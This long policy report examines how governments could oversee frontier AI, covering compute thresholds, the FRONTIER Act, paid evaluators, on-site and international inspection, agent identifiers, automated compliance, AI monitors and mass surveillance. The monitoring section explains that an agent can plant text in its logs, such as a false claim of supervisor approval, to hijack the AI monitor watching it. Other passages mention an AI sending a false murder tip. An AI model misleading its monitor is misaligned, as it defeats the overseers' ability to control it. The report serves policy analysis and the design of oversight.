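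In December 2026 it became clear that the threshold of 10^26 training operations misses many advanced models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than this. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to count reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards. Counting it would not bring these models over the threshold, because Anthropic's totals already include it, according to a clarification on Twitter cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

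Outsiders can't tell which Claude models are above the threshold. Someone replying to the same forum post guesses that the largest ones are above it and several of the Opus models are below it. According to Our World in Data, about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. Kaplan adds that public compute estimates for Claude have typically been too high. So Epoch AI's forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 may also be too high, at least for Anthropic's share.

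Better training methods make a fixed compute threshold less useful every year. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds annually, a rival could match a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations by using about 6.7 × 10^25 a year later. The threshold would cover the first company to reach a dangerous ability but not the companies that followed.

The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could respond to this problem. Defenders of thresholds can reply that they only determine where officials look first, and that a simple count is harder to dispute than a test of abilities. That is a good argument for having a threshold, but not for allowing the regulator only to raise it. Lowering it to the EU's 10^25 would cover the missing models, but 103 to 306 models are forecast to exceed that level by the end of 2028.

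OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute. But models learn to write code and solve science problems during reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan points out, loss doesn't measure. Such a limit would also give a company a reason to shift effort to that stage.

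### Rules for large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research rather than to particular models. Some of the danger arises inside a company before it releases anything. For example, one of the break-ins during Anthropic's tests involved an early version of a model. Officials would also have fewer things to track, since Epoch AI's list has 12 developers but at least 33 models.

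The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches in three tiers:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; pay for an annual audit; normally report on risks from internal use every three months |
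| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed evaluator, who reports at least every six months |

An earlier draft bill, from June, would have counted a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeded $500 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Spending is a better sign of danger than revenue, because a company can train a powerful model long before it has many customers. However, the FRONTIER Act requires both high spending and high revenue, so a laboratory that spent $8 billion and sold nothing would not count as large.

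The first tier, on which the other two depend, has a bigger gap. A company with $20 billion in revenue would have none of these duties if it kept every model just below 10^26 operations. Anthropic probably doesn't do this, but the bill would still leave out many of its models, because the safety framework and incident reports cover only frontier models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that sent the false murder tip, would almost certainly be exempt.

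Congress could close this gap by using spending alone to decide which companies the law covers, and then covering all their models. That would still leave out a small firm that downloads a powerful model and cheaply removes its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach can at least make the original developer consider that risk before releasing the model. No oversight office could follow thousands of small firms, so rules on how people use AI have to cover most of them.

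### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private companies do most of the regulator's work:

1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve those results.
3. Each AI developer has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and may switch to another.
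4. The government checks the private regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

Officials then have to oversee only a handful of private regulators, and developers pay for the rest of the oversight. Private firms can also hire faster than a government and offer salaries closer to those of AI companies.

The first step is the hardest to carry out for AI. An aviation authority can measure safety by counting crashes, but regulators have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Under the FRONTIER Act, which takes a similar approach, evaluators judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Two competent evaluators' estimates of that risk could differ by a factor of a hundred, and the government might learn who was right only after a disaster. The government could instead set goals that are easier to measure, such as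 the share of planted misuse cases that a developer's screens catch. A developer might then neglect whatever isn't measured, but officials could at least tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was a voluntary version. The state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Critics objected that this would protect companies when their certified products had hurt someone. Supporters could answer that a voluntary scheme has to offer companies something, but SB 813 would have made it harder to win lawsuits, which are one of the few ways to discover that a certifier has missed a fault.

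### The dispute over licences in Congress

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would create a new official in the Department of Commerce to license the evaluators. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

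Few officials would be needed to read the resulting reports. Suppose there are ten large developers, six of them very large. Each year, they and their evaluators would send the department at least 12 assessments, 12 follow-up reports, ten audits and 40 summaries of internal risks. If each of these 74 documents took an official two weeks, three or four people could read them all. If each very large developer had 20 evaluators, another 120 people would work on the companies' premises.

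In October, Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under this draft, evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But they would certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them, Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The draft departs from *Regulatory Markets*, in which an Anthropic co-founder made licences the main way for a government to keep private regulators honest.

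Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, sees much the same competition as an advantage because developers will avoid evaluators who are slow, incompetent or expensive, though presumably they will also avoid strict ones. The foundation relies on licensing to prevent this, since an evaluator could lose its licence for biased or shoddy work. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would still compete but would not risk losing a licence.

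The threat of losing a licence is weaker if only two or three evaluators have one. Revoking one evaluator's licence could leave several developers without an evaluator, so the regulator might hesitate. The FRONTIER Act at least requires an annual report to Congress on how many evaluators there are and whether they can meet the demand.

Licences also have drawbacks. Writing the rules and approving the first applicants would take many months, and small non-profit evaluators might struggle with the paperwork. A government could also misuse licensing to control who may inspect a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft partly to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it. Congress could reduce the risk of such misuse by letting rejected applicants appeal to a court, and licensing would still give the public some assurance that evaluators are competent.

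The bills also differ in what happens after an evaluator finds an imminent danger. Under both, the department would hear of it within 72 hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or up to 90 on a final one, and could renew the suspension only on a fresh finding. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. A court better protects a company from an arbitrary order, but a dangerous model could stay in use while the judges decide.

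After safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill, the company's head of federal affairs called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

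Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act both let developers pay their own evaluators, and the FRONTIER Act also lets developers choose them. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the results. The FRONTIER Act has the same ban for the annual audits but leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed evaluators to the regulator.

Such a ban doesn't remove the evaluator's interest in pleasing the client. If an evaluator earns $10 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years, a harsh first report puts the remaining $40 million at risk, even though no payment depends on the report's findings.

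The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories. Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%.

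The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned each one an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under these rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

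The trial tested these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than judgements about catastrophic risk. Even so, the size of the change suggests that the auditors could already measure correctly but lacked a reason to report the results accurately.

The FRONTIER Act includes only some of these remedies, and it does not let the regulator assign evaluators. To assign them, a regulator would need enough licensed evaluators to choose from, and companies would object to showing their secrets to a firm they hadn't picked. The bill already lets developers impose security rules on evaluators, which should answer much of that objection.

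The bill lets the regulator order a new assessment at any time to check an earlier one. It doesn't require a different evaluator, so the regulator would need to insist on one. If the regulator repeated three of the 12 assessments each year, it would be fairly likely to catch a careless evaluator within a few years.

Repeat checks have found problems even in auditing, where professionals are licensed and can be sued. In 2023, the board that inspects American accounting firms found serious deficiencies in 46% of the company audits it reviewed. The board picks many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

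Liability is a third remedy, and the FRONTIER Act mostly rules it out. Nobody could sue a licensed evaluator over a catastrophe unless the evaluator's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence of this. This is presumably because few firms would take the work if one mistake could cost them billions. A firm worth $20 million can't pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so the threat of a claim above that amount would not deter it further. But Congress could have let victims sue for negligence up to a fixed amount, which insurers might be willing to cover.

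An evaluator's independence also depends on what it may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that other developers would not see confidential information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could demand the full version of an assessment and review whether the company had removed too much from the public one.

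### Inspectors on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They work there full time, read the operator's logs, watch repairs and tests, and can call in specialists from a regional office. The commission limits inspectors to about seven years at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the people who run it.

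Large American banks have had many more examiners. In 2012 about 110 of them, from two agencies, worked inside JPMorgan Chase, according to the New York Times. The bank is also far larger than a power plant, so the comparison changes if one counts inspectors per employee:

| | Nuclear plant | JPMorgan Chase, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | 2 | About 110 |
| Employees | About 700 | About 260,000 |
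| Employees per inspector | 350 | About 2,400 |
| Twelve AI developers, same number per site | 24 | 1,320 |
| Twelve AI developers with 5,000 employees each, same number per employee | About 170 | About 25 |

The 5,000 employees are an assumption, and the real number varies widely between companies. The nuclear ratio per employee seems the most suitable of these, because a few thousand people at an AI developer can change its product completely within months. It would mean about 14 inspectors per company, or 42 for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together, well below the 71 people in the EU AI Office's two enforcement units. Covering all 12 developers would take more than twice the staff of those units.

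The companies could easily afford this. Nuclear plants and banks pay most of the cost of their own supervision through fees. If an inspector costs $400,000 a year including overheads, 14 of them cost $5.6 million. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, about 600 times as much. Finding the inspectors would be harder than paying for them, because the companies they would inspect want to hire the same people.

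On-site inspectors could test a company's screening themselves and would hear about problems early. An inspector in OpenAI's offices would have had a good chance of learning about the wiki incident in the weeks before it became public.

But inspectors on site can miss serious problems. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid ate almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel over several years. Workers discovered the hole in 2002, although federal inspectors had been at the plant throughout. At JPMorgan, none of the 110 examiners sat in the offices of the unit whose trades lost over $6 billion in 2012. Inspectors who spend years inside a company may also come to share its view of what is normal.

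Rotating staff reduces this last problem, and occasional visits by a second team can uncover what the resident inspectors have stopped noticing. The JPMorgan case also suggests that an AI inspector shouldn't spend all day with the safety team. The failures Anthropic has disclosed involved test environments and contractors' platforms, which a visitor might never ask to see.

Anthropic plans something similar without a law requiring it. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company intends to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. This could start sooner than any public scheme and would show how many people the work takes. Unlike federal inspectors, however, these evaluators would be there at the company's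 invitation.

### International inspection

Governments that don't trust each other's inspectors could use an international agency. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civil uses to weapons. In the early 2020s it had about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, or about one inspector for every five sites. They carried out about 3,000 inspections a year on a budget of roughly €150 million from member states, or about €115,000 per site.

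So few people can cover so many sites because nuclear material obeys simple bookkeeping. For each facility, the agency calculates:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 60 kg, ships 80 kg and ends with 479 kg, 1 kg is missing. Inspectors weigh and measure a sample of the stock to check the plant's figures, then judge whether measurement errors could explain the gap. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as the amount from which someone might make a bomb, so it knows how large a gap matters.

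Between visits, the agency uses seals and cameras. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and if nobody has, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. Many of the devices send data to the agency's offices, which saves further trips.

AI chips share some of the features that make this possible:

| Feature | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes, one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones |
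| Inspectors can count or weigh it | Yes | Yes |
| Large sites that are hard to hide | Mostly | Yes for the largest data centres |
| Instruments can detect how someone has used it | Often, from radiation and traces | No |
| The danger stays in the material | Yes | No, a trained model is a file that anyone can copy |

Inspectors could therefore check that 50,000 chips are still in the building where a country said they were. A seal on the door would not show what the chips had computed, though, and the same chip can train a dangerous model and recommend videos on the same day.

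In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would read the records from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that each fingerprint came from a permitted training run.

A large run is easy to catch this way. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in training. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If a treaty covered ten million chips, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 29,000 by sampling about 1,000. A run of 10^25 operations would take only 2,900 chips, so inspectors would have to sample about 10,000.

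Sampling fails if the chips aren't on the list, and 2,900 chips are much easier to hide than 29,000. This is why backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for proposed treaties that rely on verifying compute. If companies can build leading models with less than 10^26 operations, inspectors have to find smaller sites. Lower compute requirements do make verification harder, but Anthropic's figures don't show that a secret laboratory could build a leading model with so little compute. Anthropic has methods that others may not know, and finding them takes compute-intensive experiments. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

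Countries can also refuse to cooperate. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. The agency can't force its way in. It can only report the refusal to other governments, which is still useful as a warning. With nuclear weapons, those governments usually have months or years to react, but a government that already had the chips might need only 100 days to train an AI model.

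At the IAEA's ratio, 500 large data centres would need only about 100 inspectors. They would probably need more, because IAEA inspectors can leave a sealed container alone for months, while the computations in a data centre change every day.

### Registers and agent identifiers

Registers are meant to help officials find out who is responsible for a system after something goes wrong. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems in sensitive uses such as hiring. Most of the database will be public, and providers will have to enter each system's name, purpose, instructions for use and the countries where it is available. Only public bodies have to register their own use of a system. An official who learned that a hiring tool discriminated could therefore look up its provider, but would have to ask that provider which employers had bought it.

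AI agents need more specific measures, because a person who deals with one may not know that it is an AI. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes identifiers that an agent would show to the websites and people it deals with. An identifier could link to a record of the underlying model, its developer and the organisation that runs the agent. The paper also discusses logs of an agent's activity.

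If an agent without an identifier cancels 40 appointments at a hospital overnight, the hospital may have only the address of a cloud company's server. An identifier would let an official find out which company ran the agent and ask that company for the log of the run. The official could also ask the developer who else uses the same version, and warn those users before the next night. In the Philadelphia case, an identifier on the form would have let the police see at once that an AI had sent the murder tip.

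Officials can review logs only if organisations still have them. The AI Act requires organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, so under a rule like that the company could have deleted the evidence before anyone looked.

Criminals won't label their agents honestly, and someone who runs a model on a private computer can leave the identifier out. Websites could respond by refusing payments or account changes from agents without a valid identifier. This wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but most known incidents involved agents whose operators had no reason to hide them. Identifiers also threaten privacy because companies could use them to track a person's agent from site to site. To reduce this risk, the public record could name only the organisation that runs the agent, and the organisation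 would reveal the user's name to officials who had a legal right to ask for it.

A register is easy to consult but takes work to keep accurate. Nobody had been checking Britain's official register of AI systems closely enough to make government departments use it. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no department had entered a system since the government made this mandatory.

If a million deployments were registered, checking a random 1% each year at half an hour per entry would take 5,000 hours, or about three officials' full-time work. The officials would find missing contacts and outdated descriptions, but half an hour is too short to tell whether a system works safely. The sample would also miss unregistered systems, so the officials would need to start some checks from complaints, advertisements or the websites of companies that use AI.

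## Proposals to automate the work of the overseeing body

Extra inspectors and private evaluators would still have to read most of the material themselves. Under other proposals, the overseeing body would use software to do much of that reading. The most modest would give officials an AI assistant, and the most sweeping would have machines monitor everyone all the time.

### AI assistants for officials

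Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have had an AI assistant called Elsa since June 2025. It summarises reports of side effects, compares drug labels and writes code, as McNulty reported in *FDA Launches Agency-Wide AI Tool to Aid in Scientific Review* (2025). The agency said it was also using Elsa to "identify high-priority inspection targets", according to Futurism. Mistakes in that task are harder to notice than mistakes in a summary, which an official can check against the original document, because a factory that the software wrongly ranks as safe may not be inspected.

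Some FDA reviewers reported that early versions of Elsa invented studies or misrepresented real ones. The agency's head of AI conceded that Elsa could "hallucinate", or make things up, and said that staff didn't have to use it. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, other officials told a conference that Elsa could not hallucinate when it worked from a library of documents, but an employee told RAPS (2025) that uploading the relevant documents had probably reduced errors.

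An expert quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* agrees that source documents help, but warns that the remaining errors may be harder to spot. Suppose an assistant makes 50 errors in 1,000 summaries and officials catch 80% of them, so ten get through. A better version makes only ten errors, but they are so plausible that officials catch 20% of them, so eight get through. The officials' decisions would barely improve even though the assistant makes one-fifth as many errors.

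There is little public evidence of how often Elsa is wrong or how much time it saves. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) quotes the law firm Hogan Lovells: "It's not clear how the agency defines success for Elsa". The complaints date from 2025, and the tool has changed a great deal since. The FDA has replaced the underlying model, and in 2026 it announced version 4.0 and a platform combining more than 40 of its data sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. To measure the benefit, the agency could give two groups of reviewers the same old applications with known errors, let only one group use Elsa, and compare how long each group took and how many errors it found.

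In 2011 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau invited bids for software that would check every loan a bank had made for technical violations before an examiner arrived. In *I wrote about the future of compliance 15 years ago*, Van Buskirk recalls that the bureau never got the tool it had described, because its priorities shifted, the choice of a supplier stalled and the politics changed. His company sells compliance software, so he has an interest in reviving the idea.

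Automation could let an overseeing body check every case instead of a sample. If 1% of a bank's 50,000 loans contain a technical error, an examiner who samples 200 will find about two, while software that checks them all could find 500. But this works best for rules that a computer can apply exactly, such as a requirement that the interest rate a bank charges match the one in the contract. It is less suited to judging whether an AI developer has taken a risk seriously enough.

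### Automated compliance

AI could also do the compliance work of the companies that officials oversee. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that future AI systems will perform many of the tasks that regulation requires, at low cost and largely on their own. These systems could test other models, monitor them for incidents, write the required reports and correspond with the regulator. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, but both think cheaper compliance would ease the tradeoff between safety and innovation.

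Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that companies can realistically comply with AI rules at the necessary speed and scale only by running algorithms that keep steering a system towards compliance throughout its life.

Some costs and delays will remain. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that an AI agent can't guard the door of a data centre, and that some tests need human testers. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), software can't shorten the wait.

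They also propose "automatability triggers", clauses that delay a duty until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of models that would substantially help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed which:

- could tell whether the law covered a given model, with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives;
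- was available to every affected company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
- produced a summary that a person could easily interpret and review.

The trigger would protect small companies, which can't afford to hire biologists for every model. But the 1% limit on false negatives would be very hard to verify. By the 3/n rule, the test would have to identify about 300 models known to be dangerous without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit, and there may not be that many such models. The clause leaves the decision to the Secretary's reasonable discretion, so the Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but then the 1% limit would mean little.

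O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous ability might arrive before the tool that tests for it, and the law would then start too late. They also acknowledge that someone could misuse the test to train a model to be better at making pathogens. They expect triggers to encourage companies to build compliance tools, because the law would create a market for them. However, the developers best able to build such a tool might not want the law, which would give them a reason not to build it. Congress could weaken that incentive by setting a date on which the duty starts even if no tool exists, and public money could pay for the tool.

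### Cheap reports and the people who read them

Making reports easier to write can create more work for officials. The FRONTIER Act would produce an estimated 74 documents a year, which would occupy three or four readers. If AI made writing reports almost effortless, Congress might also ask ten large developers for a report every week. At two days' reading each, those 520 reports a year would need another four or five officials.

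Banks show how large the increase could be. In 2017, the large American banks covered by a survey filed one report of suspicious activity for every 25 alerts. If software could write a report on every alert at no cost, a bank that feared a fine would have little reason to drop any alerts, and the authorities could receive 25 times as many reports.

Automated reports might be more accurate. According to LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, an essay by O'Keefe and Frazier, companies commonly submit wrong or outdated information, and many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account. Software that takes its figures directly from a company's logs could reduce these errors, but it would not give agencies the resources they lack.

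O'Keefe and Frazier want regulators, as well as companies, to automate. A company's AI could ask the regulator's AI whether a plan was lawful and get an answer almost at once. Agency staff would see the company's confidential information only if a dispute arose. O'Keefe and Frazier also expect regulators to use such tools to request narrower and more useful information, instead of collecting more of everything.

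If one AI writes the reports and another reads them, companies will learn which wording the second AI accepts. An agency can limit this by also asking for the underlying records and having people check a few randomly chosen reports against them.

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies using an approved tool properly could face fewer inspections, or that courts could presume they had complied. This would reward careful companies and save officials' time. It would also concentrate risk, because a fault in a tool used by 200 companies would affect all of them, and inspectors would be visiting them less often. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny the benefit to companies that mislead the tool, and suggest regulators wait until several suppliers offer such tools.

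### AI that watches AI

A more ambitious arrangement would have AI monitors read all the activity of other AI systems for the overseeing body and refer only exceptions to a person. Only software could keep up with billions of messages a day. It applies the same standard at all hours, and it can stop an agent before a payment leaves the account, whereas a human reviewer might not open the case until the next day. AI companies already screen their own systems this way, so the main change would be that an official chose the monitor or could test it.

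Someone has to check the AI monitor. A second AI could do it, but that AI would also need checking, as would any AI added to check it. More layers may still catch more mistakes, especially if each uses a model from a different developer, trained on different data.

People can end the regress of automated systems checking one another by comparing a checker's answers with answers they already know. They can do this by planting test cases in the traffic a monitor reads. The number of cases needed for a given precision does not depend on the volume of traffic, so 300 cases measure the monitor's sensitivity to one kind of misuse equally well whether it handles a million exchanges a day or a billion.

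The human work grows with the number of monitors, versions and kinds of misuse. Suppose 12 developers each change their monitor or model four times a year, and officials test every new version on ten kinds of misuse. That makes 480 tests a year. If software runs the cases and an official spends two days on each test, four or five officials can do them all.

Planted cases and random audits are unlikely to reveal a rare harm that nobody has thought of. Officials depend on complaints, whistleblowers and public incidents to learn of such harms.

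Unlike a smoke detector, an AI monitor reads text written by the agent it is watching, and that text can contain instructions that hijack the monitor. For example, an agent's log might falsely state that a supervisor has approved a transfer. The monitor should therefore also receive records that the agent can't alter, such as the bank's own list of payments. Some planted cases should include attempts to mislead the monitor.

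People would still have to set the threshold at which the monitor refers a conversation to a human. A lower threshold catches more fraud but exposes more innocent conversations to human readers, and no test can determine how to weigh one against the other. The people setting the threshold could begin by reading 100 cases just above a proposed threshold and 100 just below it, to see what kinds of conversations a small change would add or remove.

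### Monitoring everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the most extreme version of this arrangement in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials, a few people who wanted mass destruction could destroy civilisation.

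To show what preventing this might take, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard can see every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer watches the feed and can speak to the wearer or send an inspector, the police or a drone.

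Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global economic output. With the 2019 population of 7.7 billion, the bill would be about $1.1 trillion. (The share is below 1% only if one adjusts output for lower prices in poorer countries.)

Whether there would be enough officers depends on how often the software raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags each person once a year and an officer needs ten minutes per alarm, the system needs about 700,000 full-time officers. If it wrongly flags each person once a day, the system needs 260 million. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or 7,700 people, would use a weapon of mass destruction whatever the punishment. Even with one false alarm per person per year and one correct alarm for each of the 7,700, about one alarm in a million would point to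 a real plotter. People miss many targets even when the targets are far more common than that.

In a footnote, Bostrom suggests sending each anonymised recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least ten of them want an investigation. This would take some power away from the officers. But if each person triggered one false alarm a year, everyone would have to watch 100 recordings of strangers a year, which would take about 17 hours.

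Bostrom does not recommend building the panopticon today. He argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to develop stronger policing and global government, but explicitly leaves open whether the reasons against them outweigh it. He warns that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, enforce an intolerant majority's views and make people afraid to say anything unusual. The names "freedom tag" and "freedom officer" are deliberately Orwellian. He also worries that a country could not build a reliable system in the few days it might have after a dangerous discovery. It could build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but a future government might then switch it on for its own purposes.

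Critics disagree about how seriously to take the panopticon. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treats it mainly as a rhetorical device, but still rejects the narrower claim that a black ball would be a reason for mass surveillance. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, instead proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers know which branches to avoid. Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy the world, so a panopticon might produce more of the people it was built to catch. His main example is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who makes the idea vivid but doesn't show how large the effect would be.

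In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls the panopticon an extreme solution and suspects there are alternatives. He still asks whether a surveillance system could be "provably beneficial", with very strong guarantees that it would stop catastrophes and leave people as free as they are now. He finds it encouraging that past surveillance systems had so little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. But nobody has shown how to provide such guarantees, and a government strong enough to run the system might be strong enough to remove them.

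### Privacy when only a machine reads

The ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020) counts against a common defence of automated screening, that no person sees the harmless material. A French law let the authorities require telecommunications companies to search all their users' traffic and location data automatically for signs of terrorism. The CJEU held that this interfered with privacy regardless of how anyone used the data afterwards. It called the interference particularly serious because the search covered everyone, including people with no connection to terrorism, and said that the search could deter people from speaking freely.

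The French search did not include the content of messages, but screening AI conversations requires reading it, so an official who ordered a chatbot company to screen every conversation might face at least as strong an objection. The court did not rule out all such searches, but the law must define their limits and they must go no further than strictly necessary. The case is less directly relevant to a company that screens its own service for fraud without an order from the state.

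More precise software protects users' privacy and saves reviewers time. In the earlier example, adding a second independent screen cut the number of harmless exchanges that people read from about a million a day to about 1,000. A company could also delete the scores the software gives to conversations that pass, and look only for a short, published list of serious harms. Software would still read every conversation, and some people will reasonably object to that alone.

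### Whether sorting a queue is a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

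Using software to sort cases may legally count as making decisions, even if people have the final say. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA said that it only supplied scores and that its customers decided, but banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The court held that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays a "determining role". Otherwise the agency would not have to explain its method, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how the method worked.

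The judgment was about credit, so applying it to a review queue takes some interpretation:

| What the software does | Likely position under Article 22 |
|---|---|
| Puts suspicious accounts first, and a reviewer judges each one independently | Not a solely automated decision |
| Flags accounts, and reviewers close them almost automatically | The flag may itself be the decision |
| Closes accounts without a reviewer | Covered, if the closure affects the user significantly |
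| Ranks a person's appeal so low that nobody ever reads it | Arguable, since the ranking settles the outcome |
| Ranks companies for inspection | Generally not covered, because the article protects people |

An agency could test whether reviewers merely follow the software by slipping in some false flags and counting how many they reject. Dutch officials who received unexplained risk scores for childcare benefits would have struggled with such a test.

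The Digital Omnibus, a proposed reform package, would replace the right in Article 22 with a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. It would also allow such decisions for contracts even when a person could make them. European data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition in principle. Even in its present form, Article 22 does not help someone harmed by a fraudster whose messages the software did not flag.

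### Responsibility, power and skill

When software passes something harmful, everyone involved can blame someone else, because the official never saw the case, the company used an approved tool, and the supplier promised only a certain error rate. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training and Accuracy Concerns* wonder whether they would know if AI had influenced an agency's decision. Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, carries a notice that human experts must make all decisions, but this doesn't identify which expert relied on a wrong summary.

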